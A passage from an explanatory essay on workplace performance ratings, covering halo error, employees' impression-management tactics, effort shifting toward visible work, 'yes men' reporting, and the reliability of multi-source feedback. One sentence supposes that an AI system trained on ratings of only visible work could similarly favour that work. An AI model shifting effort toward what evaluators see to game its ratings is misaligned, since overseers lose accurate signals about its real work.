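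Lance et al. proposed instead that random error in the ratings can hide the effect of an impression. Suppose two dimensions truly correlate at .80, and random error alone would reduce this to .40 in the ratings. If the rater's general impression then raises the correlation to .60, subtracting the true correlation from the observed one gives a halo error of −.20, although the impression has actually added .20. Their reanalysis of Murphy and Reynolds's data and one other set supported this account, so halo may be more common than subtraction suggests.

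A later study, Solomonson and Lance's (1997) *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, found no relation between true halo and halo error. Raters relied both on behaviour they recalled and on their general impression, and these two influences operated independently. The impression affected all dimensions about equally, even though some were much more closely related than others. Raters who were making sensible guesses would have used the impression more for the dimensions that truly go with it. Thorndike had similarly complained that the correlations were too even.

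*Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?* (Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones, 2005), which drew on 90 years of studies, is the largest attempt to estimate how much of the correlation between rating dimensions is real rather than halo, the effect of a rater's overall impression on each score. The general factor is whatever all the dimensions have in common. One way to estimate it without a single rater's halo is to correlate one rater's scores for, say, teamwork with another rater's scores for technical quality, because the first rater's impression can't directly affect the second rater's score. After correcting for halo and three other sources of error, the paper found a general factor that accounted for 60% of the variance. It also estimated that halo inflated correlations between dimensions by 33% when supervisors gave the ratings and by 63% when peers did. At those rates,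 a true correlation of .60 would look like .80 in a supervisor's ratings and .98 in a peer's.

The 60% is an estimate of the factor's share of performance once errors are removed, and its share of the scores on actual forms is much smaller. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* reports that the factor accounts for only 27.4% in the uncorrected correlations between raters. It also cites a 2000 finding that just 21–25% of the variance in ratings reflects the person rated.

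Researchers also disagree about what the general factor means and where it comes from, according to Viswesvaran and Ones in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*. They argue that halo particular to each rater cannot fully explain it. Ability and conscientiousness are obvious candidates, since both help with most work. Another is the employee's reputation among raters, so some of the 60% may be halo that they share.

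### When the impression is a good guess

Ratings with less halo can easily be less accurate. If a supervisor scored every dimension by rolling dice, the ratings would show no halo on average, but they would not reflect anyone's performance. In case A of the table, the ratings were already perfect, so any change that reduced the correlation between them would introduce errors. In *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo*, Murphy made a similar objection to a proposal to statistically remove each person's overall evaluation from their separate scores. The overall evaluation partly reflects real performance, so the procedure removes real differences as well as error.

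Murphy and Balzer (1986), in *Systematic Distortions in Memory-Based Behavior Ratings and Performance Evaluations*, found that ratings made from memory a day later showed more halo (higher correlations between dimensions) but were also more accurate than immediate ratings. Two groups of students (46 and 36) watched four videotaped lecturers, rating half of the tapes immediately and the other half the next day. Murphy and Balzer suggest that the students forgot irrelevant detail overnight and kept a general impression that was mostly sound. However, the students had seen the whole of each tape, so that impression was based on good evidence.

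Tallarigo's own results were less favourable to delay. After two days, raters ranked the lecturers less accurately overall and showed larger halo error in absolute terms. Higher correlations between dimensions went with more accurate distinctions between ratees within each dimension, but a less accurate overall ranking. The same amount of halo can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on which kind of accuracy a researcher measures.

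If impressions and performance are both measured in standard deviations from the average, the best guess about unseen work is the rater's impression multiplied by *r*, the correlation between that impression and the true quality of the unseen work. If *r* is .60 and the impression is two standard deviations above average, the best guess is 1.2. A rater who copies the impression onto the unseen dimension would guess 2. The table shows when an impression is worth using by comparing the average squared error of three methods: guessing the average, which gives 1; copying the impression, which gives 2(1 − *r*); and multiplying the impression by *r*, which gives 1 − *r*².

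| Correlation *r* | Give everyone the average | Copy the impression | Multiply the impression by *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| .50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| .60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| .80 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Copying gives smaller errors than giving everyone the average score only when *r* is above .50. The general factor of 60% implies a correlation of about .60 between dimensions if each depends on the factor equally, but *r* would be that high only if raters knew exactly how good the person is at the work they have seen. If only a quarter of the variation in impressions reflects the person, as the figures for ordinary ratings suggest, an impression correlates about √.25, or .50, with true performance. It then correlates roughly .50 × .60, or .30, with the unseen dimension, so copying does worse than giving everyone the average.

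Raters who have seen little of the work should therefore rely less on their impression, even though they have the most gaps to fill. The correlation may also be lower for the work they miss than for the work they see, especially if employees take more care when someone is watching. Even a rater who knows the right value of *r* will give the same teamwork score to everyone who makes the same general impression. In case B, no such guess could have identified Grace as the best colleague of the four.

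## How do employees change what their evaluators see?

A supervisor's overall impression also affects the scores for unseen work, so an employee who improves that impression can score higher on every rating dimension without doing any part of the job better. Psychologists use the term "impression management" for any behaviour, honest or deceptive, meant to control how others see the person doing it. It includes both mentioning a real success in a meeting and inventing one. Employees can also shift effort from work that nobody notices to work that the supervisor will notice.

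Debus, Ingold and colleagues (2024), in *Reaching the Top?*, studied five tactics that people use at work. The table shows how Kate, the nurse with the late x-ray, might use each on the head nurse.

| Tactic | Image the person wants | What Kate might do |
|---|---|---|
| Ingratiation | Likeable | Praise the head nurse's new rota |
| Self-promotion | Competent | Mention that she calmed a patient whom two colleagues could not |
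| Exemplification | Dedicated | Stay after her shift while the head nurse is still there |
| Intimidation | Threatening | Hint that she will complain to management about a poor rating |
| Supplication | Needy | Say that the new records software defeats her, so that others do it |

Researchers often group these tactics by their aim. Employees use other-focused tactics, chiefly ingratiation, to make the evaluator like them or feel similar to them. They use self-focused tactics, such as self-promotion, to build an image of themselves. Kate's apology for the late x-ray is a defensive tactic, used to limit the damage after something has gone wrong.

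### From a compliment to a rating

Wayne and Liden (1995), in *Effects of Impression Management on Performance Ratings*, followed new pairs of supervisors and subordinates for six months. They measured the subordinates' impression-management tactics, how much the supervisors liked them and how similar the supervisors felt to them at six weeks, then performance ratings at six months. The results supported their model, in which tactics increase liking and perceived similarity, which in turn raise ratings. A compliment in the first month could therefore affect a rating in the sixth, even if the supervisor had forgotten it.

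*Impression management tactics and affective context* found a similar path among 122 salespeople and their managers in 35 firms. Managers liked salespeople more when the salespeople used supervisor-focused tactics, and gave higher performance ratings to those they liked more. Part of the effect of liking on ratings came through managers' opinions of the salespeople's interpersonal skills, as would happen with halo error. Although physical attractiveness isn't a tactic, attractive salespeople also got higher ratings by the same route.

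In both studies, early performance could be another explanation for both the supervisor's liking and the later rating. Six weeks is long enough for a supervisor to notice good work, and supervisors probably like people who do it.

*The Impact of Impression Management Over Time* (Bolino, Klotz and Daniels, 2014) studied these tactics while controlling the employee's performance. In the experiment, 86 business students supervised a new subordinate, who was working for the researchers, as he entered transactions in an accounting spreadsheet. He used ingratiation with some students and self-promotion, apologies or justifications with others. A control group saw none of these tactics. Each student rated him after each of five two-minute trials.

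The students liked the ingratiating subordinate more than the control throughout the session. His performance ratings also rose relative to the control's as the session went on, although Bolino and colleagues had predicted that the effect would fade with repetition. Apologies did not make the students like the subordinate more, and any benefit to his performance ratings faded as the apologies were repeated. If that holds on a hospital ward, Kate can't rely on apologising for every late x-ray to help her ratings.

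This is good evidence that ingratiation can raise a rating by itself, but the comparison involved only 34 students in a two-hour session. A supervisor who hears the same compliments for years may react differently.

### How large is the effect?

Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, combined 42 results from 18 articles and corrected the correlations for unreliable measurement.

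| Setting and type of tactic | Results combined | People | Corrected correlation with rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance, other-focused | 4 | 4,113 | .25 | .23 to .28 |
| Job performance, self-focused | 6 | 730 | .18 | −.04 to .39 |
| Interview, other-focused | 12 | 1,277 | .17 | .08 to .26 |
| Interview, self-focused | 20 | 2,515 | .24 | .13 to .35 |

A correlation of .25 means that employees who use other-focused tactics one standard deviation more than average tend to get ratings a quarter of a standard deviation above average. This modest advantage could decide which of two similar candidates is promoted.

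The figures for job performance come from very few studies. The narrow interval around .25 is weaker evidence than its width suggests, because one sample supplied about nine-tenths of the 4,113 people. In the other three samples, which had 388 people in total, the corrected correlation was .28.

The data don't establish that self-focused tactics work better in interviews than on the job. Peck and Levashina treat the job correlation of .18 as support for that view because it is not statistically significant, but the interval around it easily includes the interview correlation of .24.

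Earlier meta-analyses make the view more plausible. Higgins, Judge and Ferris (2003) found that ingratiation correlated .33 with work outcomes in laboratory studies and .21 in field studies, but many of these outcomes mixed performance ratings with interview ratings and measures such as pay. They found no significant relationship between self-promotion and job performance ratings.

Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi (2009), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, asked whether the way people present themselves in an interview is related to how well they later do the job. Impression management correlated .47 with interview ratings but only .15 with job performance. Because the impression management took place in the interview, the .15 does not measure how well flattery works on a supervisor and is not comparable with the .25. The .47 is about twice Peck and Levashina's overall interview figure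 of .22. Different mixes of interviews may explain part of the gap, since Barrick and colleagues found that self-presentation had particularly strong effects in unstructured interviews.

Self-promotion probably works less well on the job than in interviews because supervisors can check it. An interviewer has little except the applicant's word, whereas a supervisor who has seen someone's reports for a year knows whether they are good. Bolino and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which self-promotion no longer had a significant effect when job interviews lasted longer. *Too much self-promotion!*, by Gross, Debus and colleagues, reviews research suggesting that self-promotion also helps new employees more than established ones.

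More observation may therefore protect ratings against false claims of competence, but there's less reason to expect it to protect them against the evaluator's liking for the employee. The head nurse can check Kate's account of her own skill by watching her work, but nothing she sees will contradict a compliment about the rota. This would explain why, in the accounting experiment, the effect of ingratiation grew over five trials even though the student supervisors kept checking the subordinate's work.

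### Giving the rating to someone else

In most appraisals, the person the employee tries to impress also gives the rating. Peck and Levashina compared interviews where this was true with interviews where an observer gave the rating. The corrected correlation between interviewees' tactics for making a good impression and their ratings was .27 when the person they were trying to impress rated them, and .11 when an observer did, which was not significantly different from zero.

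Peck and Levashina had considered arguments for either result. An interviewer who has to ask questions and respond while judging may have too little attention left to separate charm from qualifications. But an interviewer who listens actively might notice the charm and discount it, while a passive observer is swayed by it. The results favour the first argument, though not conclusively. The two confidence intervals overlap, and a rough calculation from them puts the difference at about 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of two. Applicants also used the tactics less often in the studies with observers, so the two groups of studies may have differed in other ways besides who gave the rating.

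Nobody knows whether the contrast holds for job performance, because Peck and Levashina found no usable studies in which observers rated it. It may not. An observer at an interview hears everything the interviewer hears, so separating the two roles loses no information, but a manager from another ward who rated Kate would miss nearly all of her nursing as well as her compliments. That manager would have to ask the head nurse about her work, and the compliments might already have affected the answer.

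### Style or substance?

Some impression management is part of the job. A salesperson who adapts to a client's mood will probably sell more, and a nurse who makes people like her may get more cooperation from frightened patients. If the employees who charm their supervisors also charm clients, a higher rating may be fair. Peck and Levashina leave this question open, and their practical advice depends on the answer. Employers should have one person ask the questions and another give the score if the tactics distort ratings, but the interviewer may be right to reward tactics that reflect a skill the job needs.

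Comparing ratings with results is one way to study how employees change what their evaluators see. A 2026 meta-analysis by Moser, Ebner and colleagues, *Self‐monitoring and job performance*, made this comparison for self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to suit the social situation. People who do this a lot should be good at managing impressions. Across 35 samples, self-monitoring correlated with job performance at .12. The relationship appeared in supervisors' ratings but not in assessments based on outcome measures, and Moser and colleagues conclude that it seems to be more about style than substance.

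Their other main result makes this less certain. Self-monitoring was related to ratings of contextual performance, such as helping colleagues, but not to ratings of task performance, the core duties of the job. If supervisors simply overrated high self-monitors, halo error would probably have raised their task ratings too. High self-monitors may really be more helpful colleagues, and counts of sales or errors would miss most of that help. Moser and colleagues also note that the differences between types of measure are modest and that much of the variation between samples remains unexplained. The evidence leans towards biased ratings, but the correlation is only .12, whether it reflects bias, skill or both.

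Skill also affects whether the tactics work. Brouer, Badaway and colleagues (2015), in *Political Skill Dimensionality and Impression Management Choice and Effective Use*, studied 116 pairs of employees and supervisors. The strength of the link between positive tactics and higher performance ratings depended on the employee's ability to seem sincere. In jobs that involve little persuasion, such as maintaining databases, this ability mainly helps employees at appraisal time rather than in the work itself.

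### When the tactics fail

In Debus and colleagues' sample of 237 employees, the group that rarely used any of the five tactics had the highest salaries and the most promotions. These results can't show that restraint leads to promotion, since people who already earn well may feel less need to impress anyone.

Debus and colleagues' second sample, of 268 employees, included supervisors' recommendations for rewards such as raises and promotions. The employees who concentrated on ingratiation, self-promotion and exemplification got the best recommendations, and those who used few tactics came second. Debus and colleagues class the recommendations as an objective measure of career success, but a recommendation is a supervisor's opinion, so the tactics can affect it just as they affect a rating. That may be why the tactics looked most useful on this measure.

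Tactics can also create impressions that employees don't want. Debus and colleagues cite research in which supplication made people look lazy and intimidation made them look bossy. They also describe a study in which students who used all five tactics heavily were less popular as team members than students who used few tactics or only the positive ones.

Gross and colleagues studied 195 work groups and found that employees who promoted themselves to their supervisor got higher ratings of performance and promotability only in groups where self-promotion was uncommon. They suggest that a supervisor notices one person's claims more easily when few others make any. Groups where self-promotion was common were less cohesive, and less cohesive groups tended to get lower ratings for their overall performance. The study is correlational, though, and low cohesion may itself lead people to promote themselves.

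### Effort that moves to the visible part of the job

Employees can also raise their ratings by doing excellent work where the supervisor will see it. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* how this may harm an employer.

Economists had usually treated performance pay as a trade-off between effort and risk. A bonus for output gives employees a reason to work hard but also exposes them to bad luck. That trade-off does not explain why firms so often pay fixed wages. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why firms do this even in jobs where employers have good, objective measures of output and employees respond strongly to incentives.

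In their explanation, most jobs contain several tasks, and time spent on one is not available for another. Suppose the employer can measure only one of two tasks. A bonus for that task raises the reward for each hour spent on it but not for hours spent on the other, so the employee moves hours to the measured task. If the neglected task matters enough, the employer loses more on it than it gains on the measured one, and would do better with a smaller bonus or none.

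Suppose an engineer has ten hours to divide between features that the supervisor will see and testing that nobody checks. The value of the work is 10√*v* + 10√*u*, where *v* is the number of visible hours and *u* the number of unseen hours. Because of the square roots, each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The first hour of testing adds 10, while the fourth adds only 2.7. An even split is therefore best for the employer and yields 10√5 + 10√5, or 44.7. Spending all ten hours on features yields 10√10, or 31.6.

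Under flat pay, an engineer who finds the two tasks equally tiring has no reason to refuse an even split. But if the engineer cares only about money, even the smallest bonus for visible work is reason to spend all ten hours on it, and the employer then pays more and gets nearly 30% less.

Most people care somewhat about doing the whole job properly. Suppose the bonus makes the engineer value a point of visible output 1 + *s* times as much as a point of unseen output, where *s* is the strength of the bonus relative to the engineer's concern for the work. At the margin, another hour adds 5/√*v* points to the visible work or 5/√*u* points to the testing. The engineer stops moving hours from testing to visible work when (1 + *s*) × 5/√*v* equals 5/√*u*, which gives *v* = (1 + *s*)²*u*. The last column of the table shows how many hours the engineer would have to work, split in the same proportions,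 to match the 44.7 points that the employer gets under flat pay.

| Strength of bonus, *s* | Visible hours | Unseen hours | Value of ten hours' work | Hours needed to match flat pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat pay) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 44.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 42.4 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 12.5 |
| No concern for unseen work | 10.0 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 20.0 |

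A weak bonus does little damage, so it can be worthwhile if it also persuades the engineer to work longer. Suppose a bonus of any strength raises the total from ten hours to twelve. The value of the work is 46.5 with a bonus strength of 1, which is better than under flat pay, but only 43.8 with a strength of 2. The best bonus here is a weak one, even before counting its cost.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also argue that if the unmeasured task is essential and people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, the employer should pay a fixed wage, even to employees who do not mind risk. Alternatively, the employer can divide the work so that employees with strong incentives have no unmeasured tasks to neglect. One employee does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another does the tasks that are hard to measure, for a fixed wage.

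An appraisal that affects pay or promotion acts as a bonus for visible work, so it gives employees a reason to favor that work. This is true even if employees deceive no one and the supervisor rates the visible work perfectly. Better measurement could even make the problem worse, if it encouraged the employer to attach more money to the score. The same incentive could affect an AI system trained on ratings of only the work people see.

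The damage is greater if the supervisor also fills gaps from a general impression. Suppose one engineer splits the hours evenly between features and testing, while a colleague does no testing. The supervisor sees features worth 22.4 from the first and 31.6 from the second. If the supervisor assumes that each person's testing is as good as their features, the estimates for the whole job are 44.7 and 63.2. The true values are 44.7 and 31.6, so the supervisor ranks the wrong person first. In practice, untested features eventually break, and the colleague may then lose the advantage.

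### A test in Chinese factories

Most employers can't test this model with their own records, because they have no measure of the work they don't see. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment that measured this work among factory workers in China. The workers received a bonus for the quantity they produced, and management observed only quantity, so the researchers hired inspectors to check quality secretly.

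The workers traded quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those with flat-rate base pay. Hong and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that these workers produced much more after the bonus began, and that the quality of their work fell sharply. Workers whose base pay was already a piece rate (a set amount per item) produced only slightly more, with no effect on quality.

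This difference fits the model. Piece-rate workers already had a reason to favour quantity before the experiment, so the bonus changed little. If quality stays stable after an employer introduces a bonus, it may already have fallen when the employer began to pay by the item.

The experiment needed secret inspections because the managers' own figures would have shown only the rise in output. Whether the factories lost money overall depends on the cost of a defective item. Quality in a factory is relatively easy to inspect once someone decides to do it, but the unseen part of a nurse's or an engineer's job is often harder to check. Employers in those fields therefore have more reason to worry about the same trade-off, but more difficulty confirming it.

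### Telling evaluators what they already believe

In some jobs, the work consists of giving the supervisor information, which the supervisor judges by comparing it with what he or she already thinks. The economist Canice Prendergast analysed this situation in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). In her argument, employees have a reason to agree with a supervisor who has no better way to check their work, even if the supervisor does not enjoy agreement. Peck and Levashina's analysis also includes opinion conformity, as an other-focused tactic meant to make the supervisor like the employee.

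Suppose a manager asks an analyst how long a project will take. The manager privately expects 12 weeks, but the analyst investigates and concludes that it will take 20. Nobody can assess the analysis objectively before the project ends, so the manager rates the analyst by how close the report comes to the manager's own estimate. This is reasonable if the estimate has some basis in fact, because a careful analyst will on average come closer to it than a careless one.

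If the analyst has no idea what the manager thinks, the best strategy is to report 20, the analyst's own conclusion. Both people are estimating the same thing, so that conclusion is also the best available guess at the manager's. If the analyst knows that the manager expects 12, reporting 12 earns the best rating. If the analyst has only a hint that the manager expects 12, and considers the hint and the evidence equally good guides to the manager's view, the best report is 16, halfway between the two.

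The manager then makes a worse decision. A manager who gives equal weight to both opinions would plan for 16 weeks after an honest report of 20, but plans for 14 after a report of 16. The manager's first guess counts twice, once directly and once through the analyst. The manager also feels more confident, because the analyst seems to have confirmed much of that guess independently.

The employer could remove the temptation by paying the analyst the same whatever the report contains. But the analyst would then have less reason to investigate properly, so the employer has to choose between more effort and more honesty. Managers can avoid some of this problem by keeping their opinions to themselves until the report arrives. That is harder for a supervisor who talks to the analyst every day than for an evaluator whose opinions the analyst has never heard.

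## Do several evaluators with different views give a fuller picture?

Many organisations use multi-source feedback, also called 360-degree feedback, to make up for what one supervisor misses or misjudges. Supervisors, peers, subordinates and sometimes clients rate the same person, who usually completes a self-rating too. Extra raters could improve the result because their errors may average out, or because they saw work that the supervisor didn't.

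The argument for averaging several evaluators' scores starts from the standard estimate that one supervisor's ratings have a reliability of .52. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) calculated this figure from 40 studies of supervisors' ratings. It is usually read to mean that 52% of the variation in one supervisor's scores would also appear in a second supervisor's, and that the other 48% is the first supervisor's own error.

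Suppose the errors are independent, so that knowing one rater's error does not help predict another's. When an employer adds two supervisors' scores, the part they share doubles, so its variance quadruples to 4 × .52, or 2.08. The errors partly cancel, so their variance only doubles, to 2 × .48, or .96. The reliability of the total is then 2.08/(2.08 + .96), or .68, and the average has the same reliability. More generally, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of *k* raters, each with a reliability of *r*, a reliability of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Three supervisors reach .76 and four reach .81.

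Peers agree with one another less than supervisors do. Figures from Shen and colleagues imply a reliability of about .42 for a single peer, so an employer would need three peers to match the reliability of two supervisors.

Recent reviews report higher reliability. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples, using a method that stops very large studies from dominating the result, and found a reliability of .65. The estimate was .57 for managers and .68 for other employees, and the paper advises against using one overall figure. *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2023) also found .65 in 22 samples where both raters directly supervised the employee.

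These results help explain the lower .52, which comes mostly from Rothstein's ratings of supervisors, whose second rater did not have to be a direct manager. If .65 is right for ordinary employees with two direct supervisors, averaging two raters' scores gives a reliability of .79, and averaging four gives .88.

### When all the raters miss the same work

The Spearman–Brown formula treats everything the raters agree on as performance. When raters share a mistake, as the four technicians' supervisors did, averaging their ratings does not remove it.

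Suppose that only 30 of the 52 percentage points of shared variation reflect performance, and the other 22 reflect a false impression that every rater picked up at the same weekly meeting. The table compares this case with one in which all 52 points reflect performance.

| Number of raters | Reliability of their average | Correlation with true performance, no shared mistake | Correlation with true performance, shared mistake |
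|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .52 | .72 | .55 |
| 2 | .68 | .83 | .63 |
| 4 | .81 | .90 | .68 |
| 10 | .92 | .96 | .73 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | .76 |

Ten raters who share the mistake do about as well as one rater without it. An employer with only the ratings can't tell the two cases apart, because the reliability is the same in both. The same would be true of a panel whose members all rate an AI system from its final answer.

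Evaluators can share a mistake even without a meeting. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* gives the example of supervisors who share a bias against a group of employees. The bias makes their ratings agree more, so the ratings look more reliable.

The formula can also underestimate what a second rater adds. Suppose the employee's client work and logistics work are equal halves of the job, and each supervisor judges one half perfectly but never sees the other. If performance in the two halves correlates at .30 across employees, the two sets of ratings also correlate at only .30, and the formula gives their average a reliability of .46. But the average measures overall performance exactly, because the two ratings together cover the whole job.

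### Is disagreement error or information?

Murphy and DeShon argued in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* (2000) that psychologists should not read differences between raters as measurement error. They showed that the correlation between raters can be higher or lower than the true reliability. In Jackson and colleagues' summary of the argument, raters may differ systematically because of their position, their relationship with the employee or their political motives. Position and relationship may give a rater real information about the work. Political motives also produce consistent differences, but an employer is unlikely to want to count those differences as performance.

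Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, replied that correlations between raters do measure reliability. They count a rater's leniency, halo, passing mood and random slips as error, and a second rater's scores reveal all of these. They thought Murphy and DeShon's argument led to the "radical conclusion" that psychologists could not use the traditional measurement models for job ratings, or for other measures in the field. They also wanted to keep reliability separate from validity, which concerns whether the raters' shared opinion is really about performance.

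Murphy and DeShon's rejoinder, *Progress in psychometrics*, traces the disagreement to Schmidt and colleagues' assumption that two raters are parallel tests, like two versions of the same exam. If a student gets different marks on the two versions, the difference is error. But ratings from supervisors who have watched different work are more like marks in different subjects, where a student can deserve different marks.

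Shen and colleagues defend the .52 by arguing that a company uses a hiring test for its own benefit rather than for one supervisor's, so it should want to predict what any of its supervisors would see. This is persuasive for research on hiring but less so for appraisal, where the employer wants to know about the whole job. In the example of client work and logistics, the employer needs exactly what each supervisor alone knows.

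The dispute also matters less for hiring than its intensity suggests. Correcting for a reliability of .52 multiplies every test's correlation with performance by 1.39, so, as Shen and colleagues point out, the correction does not change which test predicts performance best.

Giving raters the same view of the work can show how much of their disagreement comes from having different views. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2014 paper by Burke and others on fields such as healthcare and occupational safety, where two raters typically judge the same person at the same time and in the same setting. The paper's provisional estimate of reliability in these fields is about .80, compared with the usual .52, so more than half of the usual disagreement is gone.

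This only partly supports Murphy and DeShon. Two supervisors who watch at different times may see different parts of the job, or they may see different small samples of the same part, which is ordinary sampling error. Watching together removes both kinds of difference. The jobs also differed from those on which the .52 is based. And raters who watch together miss the same things, so an employer can't use the .80 to judge how the person works when neither is there.

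Jackson and colleagues estimated how much of the disagreement might be information by using a figure from assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates do several work exercises. In two studies, 34–38% of the variation in assessors' ratings reflected differences in how candidates performed across exercises. If the same share of the consistent differences between supervisors is information, the reliability of overall ratings in one of their samples rises from .50 to as much as .69. A hiring test that correlates .25 with ratings would then have a corrected correlation of .30, rather than the .35 that follows from a reliability of .52. Applying this share to supervisors is a guess, because organisations design assessment exercises to differ, and an ordinary week's work may vary less.

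### Splitting a rating into parts

Generalisability theory, the method Murphy and DeShon recommended, splits a rating into several parts, rather than just truth and error. Suppose peers, supervisors and patients all rate the nurses in a hospital from 1 to 7, and one of Kate's peers gives her 5.8 for teamwork. The table shows where that score comes from.

| Part of the score | Calculation | Size |
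|---|---|---|
| Average nurse | Mean of all ratings | 4.0 |
| Ratee | Kate's average from everyone, 4.5, minus 4.0 | +0.5 |
| Source | Her peers' average for her, 5.1, minus 4.5 | +0.6 |
| Rater | This peer's average for her, 5.6, minus 5.1 | +0.5 |
| Dimension and remainder | This peer's teamwork score for her, 5.8, minus 5.6 | +0.2 |

The source part, or source effect, is an opinion that raters in one role share and raters in other roles do not. The example assumes that no rater or group is generous to everyone. In real analyses, researchers estimate such generosity separately, and with enough ratings they can also separate the dimension part from the remainder. They repeat the calculation for every person rated, measure how much each part varies, and express that variation as a share of the total variation.

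Reliability is then the share of the variation that counts as signal. What counts as signal depends on what the employer wants to know, so the same ratings can have high reliability for one purpose and low reliability for another. The view of Kate that only her peers share is error if the hospital wants to know her general standing across all groups, but signal if it wants to know how she works with colleagues. An opinion held by just one peer is usually error in either case.

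### How much of a rating belongs to the role?

Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, analysed ratings of 2,350 managers on one form and 22,420 on another. Each manager had a self-rating and ratings from two supervisors, two peers and two subordinates. In the larger sample, a single rater's scores for different dimensions correlated at .81 on average, while two raters' scores for the same dimension correlated at only .21. For example, a rater's score for a manager's technical work would predict that rater's score for leadership much better than another rater's leadership score would.

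In 2000, Scullen, Mount and Goff broke down similar ratings and concluded that the rater's role hardly mattered. In *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings* (2020), Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues concluded that it mattered a great deal. They applied generalisability theory to ratings of 392 managers at a British manufacturer and 342 from other industries, with about two raters in each role.

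| Share of variation due to | Scullen and colleagues | Hoffman and colleagues | Jackson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| General performance (ratee) | 13–14% | 4% | 27–39% |
| Source | 7–9% | 22% | 31–58% |
| Individual rater | 53–62% | 55% | 4–17% |
| Dimension | 8–11% | 7% | 1–3% |

The first two columns are closer than they look. In both studies, general performance, source and dimension add up to about a third, which is the share that more than one rater can see. The studies differ in how they label that share. The groups' opinions overlap heavily. In Hoffman and colleagues' analysis, the shared view among supervisors correlated at .86 with the shared view among peers. The statistical method that Scullen and colleagues used tends to attribute such overlap to the ratee's performance, while Hoffman and colleagues' model attributes most of it to the sources. Hoffman and colleagues make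 a good case that the older method is biased under these conditions, but when the groups agree so closely, calling their common opinion a source effect is partly a choice of words.

In both studies, more than half of a rating reflects the individual rater's own view. This is the strongest argument for using several raters, because averaging their ratings reduces that part, however the rest is labeled.

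The third column is harder to reconcile with the others. Jackson and colleagues tracked each individual rater, whereas Hoffman and colleagues picked two from each role at random. For scores averaged over the items on the form, Jackson and colleagues found a reliability of at least .81 if source effects count as signal, and at most .60 if they count as error. In the manufacturing sample, the second figure was only about a third. They therefore advise employers not to average across roles.

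Part of the 31–58% attributed to source effects arises because some groups of raters are generous or severe to everyone. This accounts for 12–30 percentage points of the total. It affects comparisons between managers only when they have different mixes of raters, and it doesn't seem to be information about any of them. The part that concerns particular managers, such as peers thinking unusually well of one, is 19–28%, which is close to Hoffman and colleagues' 22%.

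### Why supervisors alone looked less reliable

The later paper by Jackson and colleagues, which also provided the assessment-centre estimate, used only the supervisors' ratings from the same two samples. Individual raters now accounted for more than 49% of the variation, and reliability was never above .50. The results were much the same when the researchers separately analysed ratings from peers, subordinates or clients.

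Jackson and colleagues attribute the change to the missing source effects. The shares have to add up to 100%, so removing a large one makes the others look larger. This must be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for the whole change. In the manufacturing sample, individual raters had accounted for 17% of the variation in scores on each dimension. Removing the source effects and rescaling the rest would raise that to about 37%, but in the analysis of supervisors alone it was 70%.

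A likely reason is that the first analysis attributed some raters' personal opinions to their roles. According to its own discussion, when an employee has only one supervisor, that person's view can't be separated from the view supervisors in general would take. The analysis also counted self-ratings as a source, and these have the same problem because they always come from one rater. The reliability of .81 is therefore probably too high. Two people in the same role appear to agree about as poorly in these samples as they do elsewhere, and an employer should not assume that one peer's rating represents the views of all peers.

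### One impression for each role

Organisations hope that each group in multi-source feedback will report on a different part of a manager's work, with the supervisor covering technical quality, peers covering teamwork and subordinates covering leadership. If that happened, the gaps between the groups' ratings would change from one dimension of performance to the next. For example, peers might rate a manager higher than the supervisor does for teamwork but lower for planning.

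Jackson and colleagues tested this in their study of all the groups and found that such differences accounted for less than 2% of the variation. A group that rated a manager higher than the other groups did tended to do so on every dimension. Each role seems to have its own overall impression of a manager, which raters copy across the form, much as a single rater does under halo error. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend that employers report one score for each role and one overall score, instead of separate scores for teamwork, motivation and other dimensions.

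That advice may go too far for raters who have just seen the work. In the simulation with junior doctors, clinicians in different roles gave clearly different scores on only two of the seven aspects. But they rated straight after the simulation, whereas the managers' colleagues had months to settle on a general opinion. In the second of Jackson and colleagues' samples, five broad categories of performance accounted for about 10% of the variation, so raters did make some coarse distinctions.

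The reason the roles differ is still unclear. Hoffman and colleagues list three explanations: the groups have different opportunities to observe, they understand the dimensions differently, or they have different aims in dealing with the manager. They also found that groups closer in rank agreed more. The shared views of supervisors and peers correlated at .86, those of peers and subordinates at .69, and those of supervisors and subordinates at .55. People in neighbouring ranks probably see more of the same work, but they may also talk to each other more and want similar things from the manager.

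Opportunity to observe could also have affected scores through the wording of the manufacturer's rating form. Its scale ran from 1, meaning the rater had never observed the behaviour, to 5, meaning the rater always observed it. A stakeholder who met a manager twice a year could follow these instructions exactly and give low scores for everything. This would produce a similar gap between roles on every dimension, which is what the analysis found. The other sample's form asked raters how far they agreed with statements about the manager, and its source effects were about half as large. The samples differed in other ways too, but scores on the first kind of scale partly reflect how often the rater sees the manager.

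### What the feedback achieves

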